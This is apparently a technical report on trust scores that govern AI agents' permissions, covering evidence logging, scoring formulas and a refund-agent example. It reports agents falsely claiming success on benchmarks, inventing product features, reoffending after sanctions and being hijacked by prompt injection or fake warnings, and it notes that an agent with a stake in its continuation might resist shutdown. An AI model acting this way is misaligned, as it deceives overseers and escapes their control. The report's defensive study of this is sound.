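# How trust scores are updated from an agent's track record and used to control what it may do

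## What a trust score for an agent is and how it controls permissions

A trust score is a number, or a short list of numbers, that summarises an agent's past conduct. An agent is a program or person that takes actions in a system. Here it is usually an AI model that calls tools to query a database, send a message or make a payment. The score rises and falls with the agent's record, and the system that hosts the agent checks the score before allowing an action. Online marketplaces and forums have scored people this way since the 1990s, but most of the specifications and experiments for AI agents date from 2025 and 2026.

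Trust score schemes respond to a defect in how software usually grants access. An administrator decides at the start what a program may do and issues a credential, which stays the same whatever the program does afterwards. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes two agents with identical credentials. One went into service yesterday, while the other has completed 200 supervised sessions over three months, asked for human help at sensible moments and rarely had to undo its own decisions. The authorization system treats them alike. Sato points out that an agent whose work has deteriorated also keeps the authority it had, and a reliable one stays under its cautious starting limits until somebody happens to review them.

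As a running example, suppose a shop puts an AI agent in charge of customer refunds. At first the agent may pay out up to $50 without approval. Because the shop also sells expensive furniture, it would like the agent to eventually handle refunds of up to $5,000. If the limit stays at $50, staff must process every larger refund, however well the agent does. If the limit starts at $5,000, a single mistake could cost the shop that much before it knows how reliable the agent is.

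### The parts of a specification

A written scheme for moving the agent between those limits describes a state machine, which is a system that is always in one of a set of states and moves between them by fixed rules when an event occurs. Here the state is whatever the system stores about the agent, mainly its score and current permission. The update is s′ = U(s, e), where s is the old state, e is the new event, U is the update rule and s′ is the new state. Seven parts recur in these schemes under different names.

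| Part | What it is | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The name or key to which the record attaches | The refund agent's account |
| Event | Something that happened and may count for or against the agent | A refund, a refusal, a customer's complaint |
| Evidence record | The log of events that feeds the score | The list of past refunds and how each turned out |
| Score | The summary of that log | A number between 0 and 1 |
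| Update rule | The formula that gives the new score from the old score and a new event, or from the passing of time | A small rise for a correct refund, a larger fall for a wrong one |
| Gate | The check that allows, refuses or refers an action, using the score among other things | The code between the agent and the payment system |
| Permission | What the gate will currently let through | Refunds up to $50, later up to $5,000 |

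Suppose a customer writes that a $42 lamp arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks at the photograph and proposes a tool call to refund $42 to the card that paid for the order. The proposal goes to the gate, which checks that the request comes from the refund agent's account, that the order exists, that the card matches and that $42 is within the current limit. All four checks pass, so the system issues the refund and adds an entry to the evidence record.

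At this point nobody knows whether the refund was right. Eleven days later the lamp reaches the warehouse, broken as described, and a clerk marks the refund as correct. That mark is a new event. The update rule takes the old score, say 0.70, and returns 0.71. The shop has set 0.90 as the threshold for the higher limit, so the permission stays where it was and the next request meets the same gate. After many more correct refunds the score passes 0.90, a manager signs off, and the limit becomes $5,000. If the agent then pays $900 to someone who never bought anything, the score drops and the limit returns to $50. (The figures are invented; later sections take up real formulas and thresholds.)

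*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a working system with the same loop, a layer of software between an AI agent and its tools. Its sample banking policy covers sending money, an action close to a refund. The agent must have a score of at least 0.8 and already hold permission to read the account balance, and the recipient's name must not come solely from untrusted material, such as a document the agent has just read. An agent that passes gets a signed token, valid for one call within 30 seconds. The score is one of seven conditions on every request. A normal result then raises the score, and an anomalous one lowers it. Refused requests also count as anomalous, so an agent that probes the policy for gaps lowers its own score.

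New agents in that system start at 0.8 by default, the score the sample policy requires for sending money, so they can send money immediately but lose that permission if their score falls. Sato recommends a baseline, the score of an agent with no record, of 0.5, on the principle that an agent should earn trust rather than start with it. The refund agent with its $50 limit follows Sato's pattern. The choice of baseline matters a good deal in the first weeks of service, when an agent has little track record.

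Designers also differ over what the state should contain. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, store an authority level from 0 to 5 and a count of consecutive good readings, because their rule raises the level only after several good readings in a row. Two agents in the same current condition can therefore have different authority because their histories differ. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give each skill its own state machine with four states: the agent only observes, drafts in isolation, drafts for a human to approve, or acts alone. A refund agent could handle claims for broken lamps alone while still drafting its replies to angry letters. Promotion requires evidence and a recorded human decision, while demotion is automatic.

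### Trust, reputation and access control

This literature uses the word "trust" in several senses. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, defines trust as the delegator's degree of belief that an agent can carry out a task in line with its stated constraints and unstated intent. It defines reputation as the "public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability". An agent's reputation is the same for everyone who looks it up, while trust varies with the delegator and the task. An agent with a good reputation may still fall short of what a particular delegator requires for a dangerous task.

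Tomašev and colleagues also call trust a private threshold that the delegator sets, which is not quite the same as a degree of belief. A shop manager may be 95 per cent sure that the agent will handle a claim correctly, and consider that ample for a $50 claim but far too little for a $5,000 one. The manager's willingness to rely on the agent changes with the amount, even though the belief stays the same. In this report, trust means one party's willingness to rely on an agent for a given task, and reputation means the shared record, or a summary of it, on which many parties base their trust. "Trust score" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since the score summarises the agent's conduct and the trust lies in the threshold that somebody sets for it, but this report uses the term because it is established.

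Both notions differ from an identity check. Authentication establishes that a request really comes from the refund agent's account, and ordinary access control then looks up what that account, or its role, may do. Both can work perfectly while the agent does harm. An attacker who hides instructions in a customer's message can steer a properly authenticated agent into a payment that its role allows. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built their gate to stop this kind of attack. Shihab and colleagues describe how access control has already moved some way from fixed roles. Systems began to use attributes of the user, then to re-evaluate decisions during a session, then to weigh risk or verify each request. Conduct-based permission adds the agent's own history to the factors used in the decision. Tomašev and colleagues write that access rights then become "not static endowments but dynamic states",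 which last only while the agent keeps up the required trust metrics.

An agent may therefore be able to do something it is not permitted to do. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, separate competence (what the agent can work out), affordance (what its tools let it attempt) and authority (what the surrounding system will allow to take effect). The refund agent may judge a $3,000 claim as well as any clerk, and the payment tool may accept any sum, but the agent's authority stops at $50. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes capability from justified authority. It adds that authority should not simply grow with an agent's maturity, because the evidence or operating conditions that justified it may lapse. Zhang and Zhang argue that a good record should be used to allocate authority only below a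 ceiling the user fixes in advance. The shop's $5,000 limit is such a ceiling if no number of correct refunds can raise it.

An agent can also get the same permissions through certification. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, test an agent privately and certify that it operates at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. Because this certificate is based on tests before deployment rather than on what the agent does in service, the shop could sensibly ask for one before the first refund, when there is no record from which to calculate a trust score.

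### From seller ratings to AI agents

The best-known predecessor of agent trust scores is the feedback system on the auction site eBay. After a sale, buyer and seller could each rate the other 1, 0 or −1 and add a short comment, and each user's running total appeared beside their screen name. Most pairs of traders would never deal with each other again, so a trader who behaved badly had little to fear from losing the other's trust. The running total let future trading partners see how earlier ones had rated that trader. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, an empirical study of the eBay system, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) note that reputations passed from person to person can deter bad conduct and discourage bad traders from entering the market at all.

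On eBay, the number helped people make a choice. Community websites later used such numbers to control permissions directly. The programming site Stack Overflow gives users points when others vote for their questions and answers, and unlocks abilities such as editing other people's posts when they reach set totals. Wikipedia's English edition lets an ordinary account edit semi-protected pages after four days and ten edits, a crude score that measures activity but not quality. Both sites use a gate and a threshold, as in the refund example, but apply them to people instead of an agent.

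Meanwhile, computer scientists began to treat trust as something a program could calculate. Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling set out a formal model of trust. In Kasbah, an experimental marketplace of the later 1990s, software agents that bought and sold books and CDs took the other side's reputation into account. Later models relied mainly on an agent's direct experience with its partner and on reports from others, and many used mathematics from game theory.

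In 2025 and 2026, the kind of agent changed as language models began to act through tools connected to real money and data. The software around a model can log every call it makes, whereas eBay depended on traders choosing to leave feedback. The shop therefore has a complete list of its agent's refunds and only needs a judgment on each one.

### Prediction and incentive

A trust score can predict how an agent will behave and give it a reason to behave well, two functions that economists have long distinguished. *Seller Reputation*, a survey of the theory by Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), illustrates the difference with a chef. Diners learn whether the chef has talent by eating the food, so reputation here is a belief about a fixed trait. The chef also chooses between fresh and cheap ingredients, and may buy fresh ones because disappointed diners will stay away. The strength of this incentive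 depends on how much the chef values future business. When everyone already knows the sellers' ability, reputation serves only as an incentive. For this case, *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* defines the objective of a reputation system as inducing high effort as often as possible.

For the refund agent, the prediction may be enough. Suppose its model and prompt never change, and it approves some unknown share of fraudulent claims. Each checked refund narrows the shop's estimate of that share, whether or not the limit affects how the agent behaves.

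A trust score gives an agent an incentive to behave well only if the future value that misconduct would destroy, plus any direct penalty, is large enough relative to the immediate gain, according to *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for AI agents. A human clerk tempted to steal $5,000 weighs it against a salary and a career, but an AI agent may select actions without giving any weight to later access. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that this is true of most deployed systems. They have no lasting preferences about their own future, and a call to a language model often carries no memory of earlier calls unless developers add one. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises the same doubt about fines, imprisonment and damage to reputation. Tomašev and colleagues, by contrast, expect reputation to create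 powerful economic incentives for agents to act reliably, since a damaged reputation would limit their future earnings, but this applies only to agents whose choices respond to future earnings.

Experiments on whether reputation improves language models' behaviour have had mixed results. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had language models write product listings in a simulated marketplace. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features at rates of 63 to 80 per cent even when told to be honest. They did so much less once it lowered their ratings and sales, but the improvement came through a short note, inserted after each fall in rating, that reminded the model to watch its reputation and sales. Stating the rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correction. In *CoopEval* (2026), which tested ways of sustaining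 cooperation between language models, reputation was significantly less effective than repeated play with the same partner. Results were better when future rounds were less likely, even though this ought to weaken reputation. In the simulated expert markets of *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest sellers, because the language models playing the customers did not punish them.

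Penalties can fail badly when an agent's instructions encourage the behavior being penalized. The starkest case is in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), which describes a simulated town of ten agents, all running on the model Grok, where agents were sanctioned for proven crimes. In the study where agents could report a crime from anywhere, 49 of 57 sanctions were followed by another crime by the same agent, typically within an hour of game time. One agent, whose profile included an instruction to create conflict, received 54 of the 57, and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. This is weak evidence about agents in general because the study used one model, had one dominant offender, and was run by researchers who had helped build the protocol they were testing.

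With the same agent, Hyland-Wood and colleagues recorded no crimes in eight runs when the system blocked every criminal action before it took effect, despite 124 attempts. The shop can limit its losses in the same way. Threatening to cut the refund limit won't deter an agent that is indifferent to the cut, but lowering the limit from $5,000 to $50 still caps the next loss.

A designer might try to make the threat of losing access work by giving the agent a stake in keeping it. DeBardeleben warns against this, because a system with a strong interest in its own continuation might hide its defects or resist shutdown. It is safer to rely on the incentives of the company that supplies the agent. If that company earns more when its agent handles large refunds, it has reason to fix whatever lowers the score, even if the agent itself does not care. Giving the agent an incentive also makes its record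 less useful for prediction. An agent that responds to the prospect of future access may behave well on $50 refunds in order to reach the $5,000 limit, in which case its record is weak evidence of how it will behave at that limit.

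## What counts as evidence and who records it

A trust score can be no more accurate than the record it is based on. Suppose 4 per cent of the refund agent's payments go to people not entitled to them, and the shop finds a quarter of these mistakes. The recorded error rate is then 1 per cent, and any score calculated from it will make the agent look four times as careful as it is. The mistakes the shop finds are also a biased sample. A customer whose genuine claim the agent refuses will usually complain, but a customer who receives $42 for an undamaged lamp has no reason to. If complaints are the shop's only evidence, an agent that pays every claim will have an excellent record.

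Designers have to choose which events to count. In AGENTCAP, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao count the results of tool calls and the gate's refusals. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an early working draft, lists how often an agent correctly refers a decision upwards, how often it exceeds its scope or budget, and how long it has been in service. Ratings by other agents are another source of evidence, and a later section covers their problems.

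Somebody must also label each event good or bad. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave the labelling to the company that deploys the agent. They treat the labels as security-critical configuration and do not let the model infer them. The designer must then decide how much each event counts. AGENTCAP takes the same 30 per cent off the score for every bad event, whether the agent skipped a required step or tried to send money to a thief. The designer must also decide whether the agent may write anything in its own record. Hood would give no weight to what an agent attests about itself.

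### The five measurements in Progressive Trust

Version 03 of Sato's Progressive Trust draft, dated September 2026, answers these questions in detail. It is one author's proposal, not an adopted standard. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and the status page for the June version lists it as an individual draft with no stream, which means that no part of the standards process had taken it up. The "Standards Track" label on the cover indicates the status Sato intends for the draft.

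The scheme divides an agent's work into sessions, each with a declared goal, such as settling one claim. Before every action, the agent submits its proposed action, its reason, and its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate then permits the action, refuses it, or passes it to a human. The gate calculates five scores, each between 0 and 1, from the log of these exchanges.

| Measurement | Source event | What raises it | What lowers it |
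|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The gate's answer, paired with the agent's stated confidence | Permission at a confidence of 0.60 or more, and most of all at 0.80 or more | Refusal at a confidence of 0.60 or more, and most of all at 0.80 or more |
| Judgment | An escalation the agent chose to make, paired with the human's decision | The human approves, redirects or, best of all, stops the action | The human approves within 30 seconds; nobody answers an urgent request; the agent keeps reporting uncertainty without escalating |
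| Effectiveness | The end of a session and the reason for it | The agent reached its goal | Time ran out or a human stopped the session (mild); the agent broke policy or lost its authority (strong) |
| Precision | An action that undoes an earlier action by the same agent | A smaller share of such reversals | A larger share |
| Adaptability | A refusal and the agent's next step | A corrected request succeeds in the same session | The agent retries without acknowledging the refusal (mild), or repeats the refused action without adapting |

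The self-assessment score is meant to expose overconfidence. An agent that declares a confidence of 0.90 should be right about 90 per cent of the time. But this scheme counts the agent as right when the gate permits its action. Suppose the refund agent declares 0.95 for the $42 lamp. The order exists, the card matches and the amount is within the limit, so the gate permits the refund and the agent earns a strongly positive entry. If the warehouse later finds the lamp intact, the entry stands because the agent correctly predicted the shop's policy, even though it misjudged the customer.

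Hood calls a score "reflexive" when it mainly reflects compliance with the issuer's own policies. Such a score shows other parties whether the issuer trusts the agent, not whether the agent behaves well. Hood recommends using observable evidence instead, but counts scope violations as observable evidence even though the issuer's policy also determines an agent's scope. The distinction between policy compliance and observable evidence is sound in principle but hard to apply to any event that a gate generates.

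For judgment, Sato gives the most credit when an agent asks about an action and the human stops it. Escalations that the policy requires have no effect. The 30-second rule, which the operator can adjust, is meant to stop agents from collecting credit with trivial questions, but the result depends as much on the manager as on the agent. A manager who approves a $3,000 claim in ten seconds lowers the score of an agent that was right to ask. Stranger still, an agent that urgently asks for help when nobody is available receives a strongly negative entry. The measurement misses agents that are confidently wrong and never ask.

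Effectiveness depends on who decides whether the agent reached its goal. In a companion draft, *The Agent Execution Protocol (AEP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), the gate decides this by comparing the final state with a target. The agent or its operator may submit the target and success conditions before the session starts, and neither can change them afterwards. This prevents an agent from redefining success after a failure, but the target may be too easy from the start. For example, if the target is "refund issued", the agent can reach it by issuing a refund even when the claim isn't genuine.

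Effectiveness is also the only one of the five measurements that Sato adjusts for difficulty. Sessions of ten or more steps count for more, by a factor the draft does not specify. The number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty and does not reflect what is at stake. An agent that needs twelve steps for a $20 claim earns more credit than one that settles a $4,000 claim in four steps. Sato is similarly rough about severity, grading entries in words such as "mildly negative" and "strongly negative" without giving them numerical values.

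Precision has an explicit formula:

precision = 1 − min(1, r / 0.05)

Here r is the number of reversals divided by the total number of changes the agent made, and 0.05 is a default that the operator can adjust. The score is 1 with no reversals, 0.8 when r is 1 per cent, 0.5 at 2.5 per cent, and 0 from 5 per cent upwards, so an agent that reverses 6 per cent of its decisions scores the same as one that reverses 60 per cent. A human can exempt reversals that outside events made necessary, such as a storm that cancels a delivery.

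Sato's own illustration gives an agent with one reversal in 47 changes a precision of 0.90, but the formula gives 0.57. The formula also overstates precision when errors go undetected. If the shop has the agent reverse every wrong payment that comes to light, the agent from the opening example, with a true error rate of 4 per cent and a recorded rate of 1 per cent, scores 0.8, whereas it would score 0.2 if every error were detected.

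Adaptability concerns what an agent does after a refusal. The gate lists which parts of the agent's reasoning would have to change for it to permit the request. A corrected request that succeeds raises the score, while giving up does not change it. In the companion draft, Sato requires the agent to state what has changed since the last attempt and has the gate reject empty answers such as "retrying".

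One event can raise one of these measurements and lower another. When a human stops a session because the agent asked for advice, judgment rises sharply and effectiveness falls a little. Sato therefore keeps the five numbers separate, since an agent that finishes its work but is overconfident calls for a different response from one that is well calibrated but often has to undo things.

### Why only signed entries count

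Sato allows the score to draw only on log entries that the gate has digitally signed. The log is append-only, so the system can add entries but never change or remove them. Anyone with the gate's public key can use the signature to check that the gate wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since. Where agents can report their own performance, Sato writes, "gaming is trivial". The rule also lets an auditor recalculate the score from the log, and the gate must be able to do the same after a restart.

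A log can also be misleading because of what it leaves out. Sato requires sessions that end in revocation to count towards the score. Otherwise, an agent heading for a bad result could provoke a revocation to stop the session from counting. A related problem is that when a program makes a decision in one place and logs it in another, the entry can be missing or wrong. To prevent this, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's software creates the decision and its log entry in the same branch of code. When it grants permission, it also writes the entry's identifier into the signed token that the agent uses.

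Even so, the agent writes part of its own record in Sato's scheme. The gate must log the agent's statement word for word, and the companion draft forbids the gate to check anything except its format. The signature on a confidence of 0.95 therefore proves only that the agent declared that number, not that it had any grounds for it. An agent can also send requests that it expects the gate to refuse, and this does not count against its self-assessment if it declares a confidence below 0.60. Sato's requirement that an agent influence its score only through its governed behaviour is therefore met only if these declarations count as behaviour.

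### Harm that nobody has found yet

Signatures protect the events in the log, but some harmful events are never logged. *AgentTriage* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing security failures in agents, notes that hashes and format checks can detect malformed or incomplete reports but "cannot reveal an event that lies outside an instrumented boundary". If the refund agent gives a customer's address to a stranger over a chat channel that the shop does not log, the leak will not appear in the agent's record. Other harmful events are in the log but look ordinary, like the refund for the undamaged lamp. The shop can estimate how many of these there are by having a clerk inspect a random sample of refunds, including those that nobody has complained about.

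Some outcomes appear only after a delay. Sato names four occasions for updating a score: the end of a session, the passing of time, a change of parameters and a rebuild from the log. None of them covers an outcome learned after the session ends. The clerk's verdict on the lamp, eleven days later, would not affect the score unless the shop also had the agent reverse the refund. At 50 refunds a day, the agent would have made 550 more by then, and a cardholder's dispute can take months to arrive.

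An append-only log can still take late evidence, since the system could add a new signed entry that refers to the old one and then recalculate the score. Sato, however, writes that the existing entry types are sufficient, so the draft would need an extension. Until the results come in, the shop would do better to treat recent refunds as undecided than as correct.

### How reliably anyone can judge an agent's work

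Labels can be wrong even when they arrive promptly. Much of the recent evidence comes from benchmarks, where judging should be easy because each task has an automatic grader. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-examined the results of five AI models on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They reran the grader on the saved output, traced whether the agent had worked out its answer or just typed it in, compared the agent's closing report with what had happened, and repeated tasks five times to see whether the result held. Of the 84 recorded passes on the 50 tasks they repeated with every model, 19 (22.6 per cent) met all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, 76 of 180 recorded passes (42.2 per cent) did.

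A pass that does not recur may still be correctly labelled, because the agent may have succeeded by luck, so these figures do not show that most of the labels were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, passed 24 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 of them every time. A trust score will average out some of this luck only if it counts many events. Wrong labels were fewer but not rare. When Sediqin and colleagues reran the grader, two to nine of each model's 15 to 24 recorded passes became failures, and one or two of its recorded failures became passes.

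The agents' own reports were much worse evidence. On 97 tasks, confirmed false claims of success ranged from 17 for Claude Opus 5 to 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. About half of Sonnet's were exaggerations that hid no specific defect, while most of the other models' false claims hid a real one. This supports Hood's advice to give self-reports no weight.

If a shop asks another AI model to label the outcomes, confident language may sway the model. Sediqin and colleagues cite Advani and colleagues (2026), who found this in judges looking for false claims of success. None of the judges scored above 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges seem to do better with specific evidence and a narrow question. Sediqin and colleagues gave a model the agent's code and the suspect values, asked whether the agent had earned its answer, and rejected the answer only if at least two of three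 votes went against it. They checked all 63 of these rejections for two of the agents by hand and found every one correct. Re-running the grader and repeating the task, which need no model's opinion, accounted for 77 per cent of all their rejections on Agents' Last Exam and 87 per cent on Terminal-Bench.

A correct result can hide bad conduct. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), cited by Sediqin and colleagues, found that agents had broken the required procedure in 27 to 78 per cent of reported successes. For example, a refund agent might reach the right decision after reading private files it should not have opened, and a reviewer who checked only the decision would mark it correct.

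The refund desk has weaker evidence than either benchmark because it has no grader to rerun and cannot repeat the same customer's request five times. Its nearest equivalent to a grader is the warehouse inspection, which covers only returned goods.

### Refused requests as evidence

Refusals avoid many of these difficulties because they are available to the gate immediately and need no separate labeling. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use them to catch probing agents. Under their default settings, three refusals in a row lower a new agent's trust score from 0.8 to 0.274. The agent loses the right to change anything after the second refusal and all its permissions after the third. Sato's adaptability score treats refusals more leniently, since an agent that corrects a refused request makes a net gain on that measure.

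The leniency is partly justified, because a gate also blocks legitimate requests. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's gate, for instance, blocks any call that lacks a required earlier step, even if its purpose is harmless. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack, the gate reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed with no attack present by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4.

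Outsiders can also cause refusals. Suppose a customer hides an instruction in a complaint, and the refund agent proposes a payment to the customer's friend. The gate refuses because the recipient's name comes only from untrusted text, and the agent's score falls. On AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 carried out the attacker's action in 33 per cent of 949 attacked cases without the gate and in none with it. But because every blocked attempt counts against the agent, a rival supplier could plant such instructions to lower its score, and so could a fraudster who would rather deal with a tired human clerk.

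An attacker may need to trigger only one refusal. Under the default settings, that lowers a new agent's score from 0.8 to 0.56. The sample banking policy requires 0.8 for sending money, so the gate will refuse the next payment even if the user properly asked for it. That refusal lowers the score to 0.392, and refusing another legitimate payment lowers it to 0.274, at which point the agent loses all its permissions. Normal calls in between would raise the score only slowly. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not report this sequence, but it follows from their rules. Their threat model includes attackers who control what the agent reads, but it focuses on stopping unauthorised actions. They do not discuss attackers whose goal is to get the agent's calls refused.

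Sato's scheme has the same weakness. If a hijacked agent declares high confidence in the planted payment, it receives a strongly negative self-assessment entry, which also blocks promotion for 30 days.

Planted text can damage an agent's record even when the gate refuses nothing. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, inserted a false "urgent compliance hold" into documents and other material that agents read during 51 legitimate tasks. On 9.8 per cent of the tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded without the warning but failed with it. With added instructions to put caution first, the figure rose to 86.3 per cent, although the model still completed 96 per cent of tasks that contained no false warning. The other two models Xiao tested also became easier to stop. Xiao did not calculate trust scores, but an agent that stops work or refers routine claims to a manager because of a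 fake warning would score lower on any measure of completed work or good judgment.

To keep agents from stopping because of false warnings, Xiao labelled the source of each piece of text and told the agent to check warnings against authoritative records before stopping. Compared with cautious instructions, this raised completion under false warnings on 15 document tasks from 13 to 100 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 33 to 73 per cent for GPT-5.4. On publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31 to 38 per cent. The experiment supplied accurate source labels, which a real system would have to produce itself. When Xiao forged the labels on the document tasks, the agents were mostly not misled, because they could still consult the authoritative record.

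For refusals, the corresponding remedy is to find out who prompted the request before counting the refusal against the agent. AGENTCAP already logs the exact reason for each refusal, so a deployer could count those caused by untrusted recipients separately. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes defences that re-run a task under altered conditions to determine whether the user or injected content drove an action, but these mainly model actions that went through and would need to be extended to cover refused ones. Each action would also have to be attributed separately, because a single session may contain both honest and hijacked work. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a defence based on tracing an agent's execution, considers attacks of this kind, which add unwanted actions alongside the task the user requested.

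The shop should not leave such refusals out of the score altogether, because an agent that strangers can easily steer is a risk, whoever is to blame. But the number of hijacked requests depends on how many attackers wrote in that week as well as on how easily the agent is steered. The shop could measure this weakness more fairly by sending the agent a fixed set of test messages that try to steer it and recording the result as a separate score. When a real attack arrives, the shop could lower the refund limit for the rest of that session and leave the long-term record unchanged.

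## How the score is calculated from the record

Even when every event is labelled correctly, the formulas used to turn the record into a score can give the same agent very different results. To compare them, suppose the shop's refund agent settles 60 claims correctly, pays one it should have refused, and then settles 20 more correctly. The gate requires a score of 0.8, as AGENTCAP's sample policy does.

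### Counting successes and failures

The simplest score is the share of successes, here 80 out of 81, or 0.988. It works badly for new agents, because a single correct refund produces a perfect score. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, avoided this with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a belief about an unknown quantity and revises it as evidence arrives. The unknown here is θ, the probability that the agent handles its next claim correctly. At the start, every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the weight of each value is proportional to

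θˢ (1 − θ)ᶠ

Statisticians call the resulting curve a Beta distribution. It peaks at the observed share of successes and narrows as the record grows. The score is the average of θ over the curve:

score = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

In effect, the formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. An agent with no history scores 0.5, one with seven successes and one failure scores 0.8, and the refund agent scores 81/83, or 0.976. The counts don't have to be whole numbers. A refund that reached the right customer two weeks late could count as half a success and half a failure.

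Two imaginary events carry little weight, so a new agent's score changes quickly, reaching 0.8 after three successes in a row. A designer can slow this by adding more imaginary events. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that does so, although it uses votes to score stored notes, not agents. The system adds ten imaginary votes, half of them favourable, to the votes cast by AI agents, and three to those cast by humans. Three favourable votes from agents then give a score of 0.615 instead of 0.8. Ten imaginary events would lower the refund agent's score from 0.976 to 0.934, and the effect would shrink as its record grew.

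The Beta score assumes that θ stays the same, so a mistake from last year counts as much as one from yesterday. It also assumes that events are independent. If a lorry accident breaks 40 identical lamps, the shop learns little more from the agent's 40 correct refunds than from the first one, but the formula counts all 40.

The score also does not show how much evidence it is based on. An agent with one success in two attempts scores 0.5, and so does an agent with 100 successes in 200, even though the shop knows almost nothing about the first agent and a great deal about the second.

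### A lower bound for small samples

One remedy is to score the agent by the lowest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with its record. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use such a score in software that manages a memory shared by several AI agents and decides which entry to keep when two agents contradict each other. Their basic trust score is the share of an agent's past entries that turned out correct. For high-stakes gates they replace it with the lower end of a 95 per cent Wilson interval, a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

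lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of events, p is the share of successes and z is 1.96, the value for 95 per cent confidence. For a flawless record, the formula simplifies to n / (n + 3.84). Ten successes out of ten give 0.72, and 100 out of 100 give 0.96. The refund agent, with one failure in 81 events, gets 0.933. If its true success rate were 0.933, a record this good would occur only about once in 40 tries.

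The Wilson bound's formula divides by n, so it has no value for an agent without a record. Jlassi and colleagues give new agents a neutral 0.5. If a gate used that figure for newcomers and the Wilson bound for everyone else, an agent's first success would cut its score from 0.5 to 0.21, and the score would not get back above 0.5 until its fourth straight success.

If the gate checks the bound after every event, the 95 per cent figure no longer holds, because it assumes a single check of a record of fixed length. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 0.9 will push its bound past 0.9 by chance if the checks continue for long enough. The shop can limit this by reviewing promotions on a few fixed dates or by using a larger z.

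### Moving averages

Many recent schemes for AI agents use an exponential moving average instead, which blends the old score with the newest result:

t′ = (1 − w)t + wx

The old score is t, the new score is t′, and x is the latest result, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The weight w determines how much the latest result affects the new score. With w = 0.1 and a starting score of 0.5, the refund agent reaches 0.999 after its first 60 successes. The failure lowers its score to 0.899, and 20 more successes raise it to 0.988.

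The rule is easy to run, since the system only has to store one number, and it adapts when an agent's behaviour changes. But an event's influence shrinks by a tenth with each later event, so the most recent 22 events carry 90 per cent of the weight. As a result, the score is about as noisy as a plain average of 19 events, no matter how long the record is. The score also rises much faster than the evidence justifies. An agent starting at 0.5 reaches 0.99 after 38 successes, when its Wilson bound is only 0.91.

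This noise matters when the penalty is permanent. In *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026), a moving average summarises how an agent's skills score in tests. If the average drops below a revocation threshold, a program on a blockchain can blacklist the agent's key or confiscate its deposit. If the shop did the same with w = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.8, the score of an agent that steadily gets 4 per cent of refunds wrong would hover around 0.96, but two mistakes in a row would drop it to 0.78. That happens by chance about once in 650 refunds, or every 13 days at 50 a day, so the shop would ban the agent even though nothing about it had changed.

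The result x can also be a grade. In *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combine quality and punctuality into a number between 0 and 1. They state that the rule makes reputation converge towards average task performance, but their own results are hard to reconcile with this. They simulated 20 agents over 50 rounds, starting each at a reputation of 0.5. Tasks succeeded 86.8 per cent of the time and earned an average grade of 0.82, yet the agents' final reputations averaged 0.488, and the highest was 0.558. A moving average of grades around 0.82 should have risen. In a worked example from the same paper, one agent has a reputation of 0.84 in round 31. Either the reported scores were not calculated with the published rule or the grades used were much lower, so the simulation is poor evidence that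 the score tracked performance.

Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, try to give the moving average a longer memory. Before blending in the latest result, they subtract one penalty for the agent's lifetime failure rate and another for its average level of anomalies over a recent window of tasks:

t′ = (1 − w)t + w(x − κΩ − μΨ)

Ω is the lifetime failure rate, Ψ is the recent anomaly level, and κ and μ set the size of the penalties. These penalties make an agent with a poor history score lower than a newer one that performs equally well today. The system keeps the result between 0 and 1. One flaw in the grade x is that even a perfect, punctual agent cannot earn 1. The grade adds four weighted measures of good work, such as success and quality, and subtracts a weighted measure of lateness. Because the five weights sum to 1, such an agent earns 1 minus the lateness weight. If all five weights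 were 0.2, no agent could rise above 0.8.

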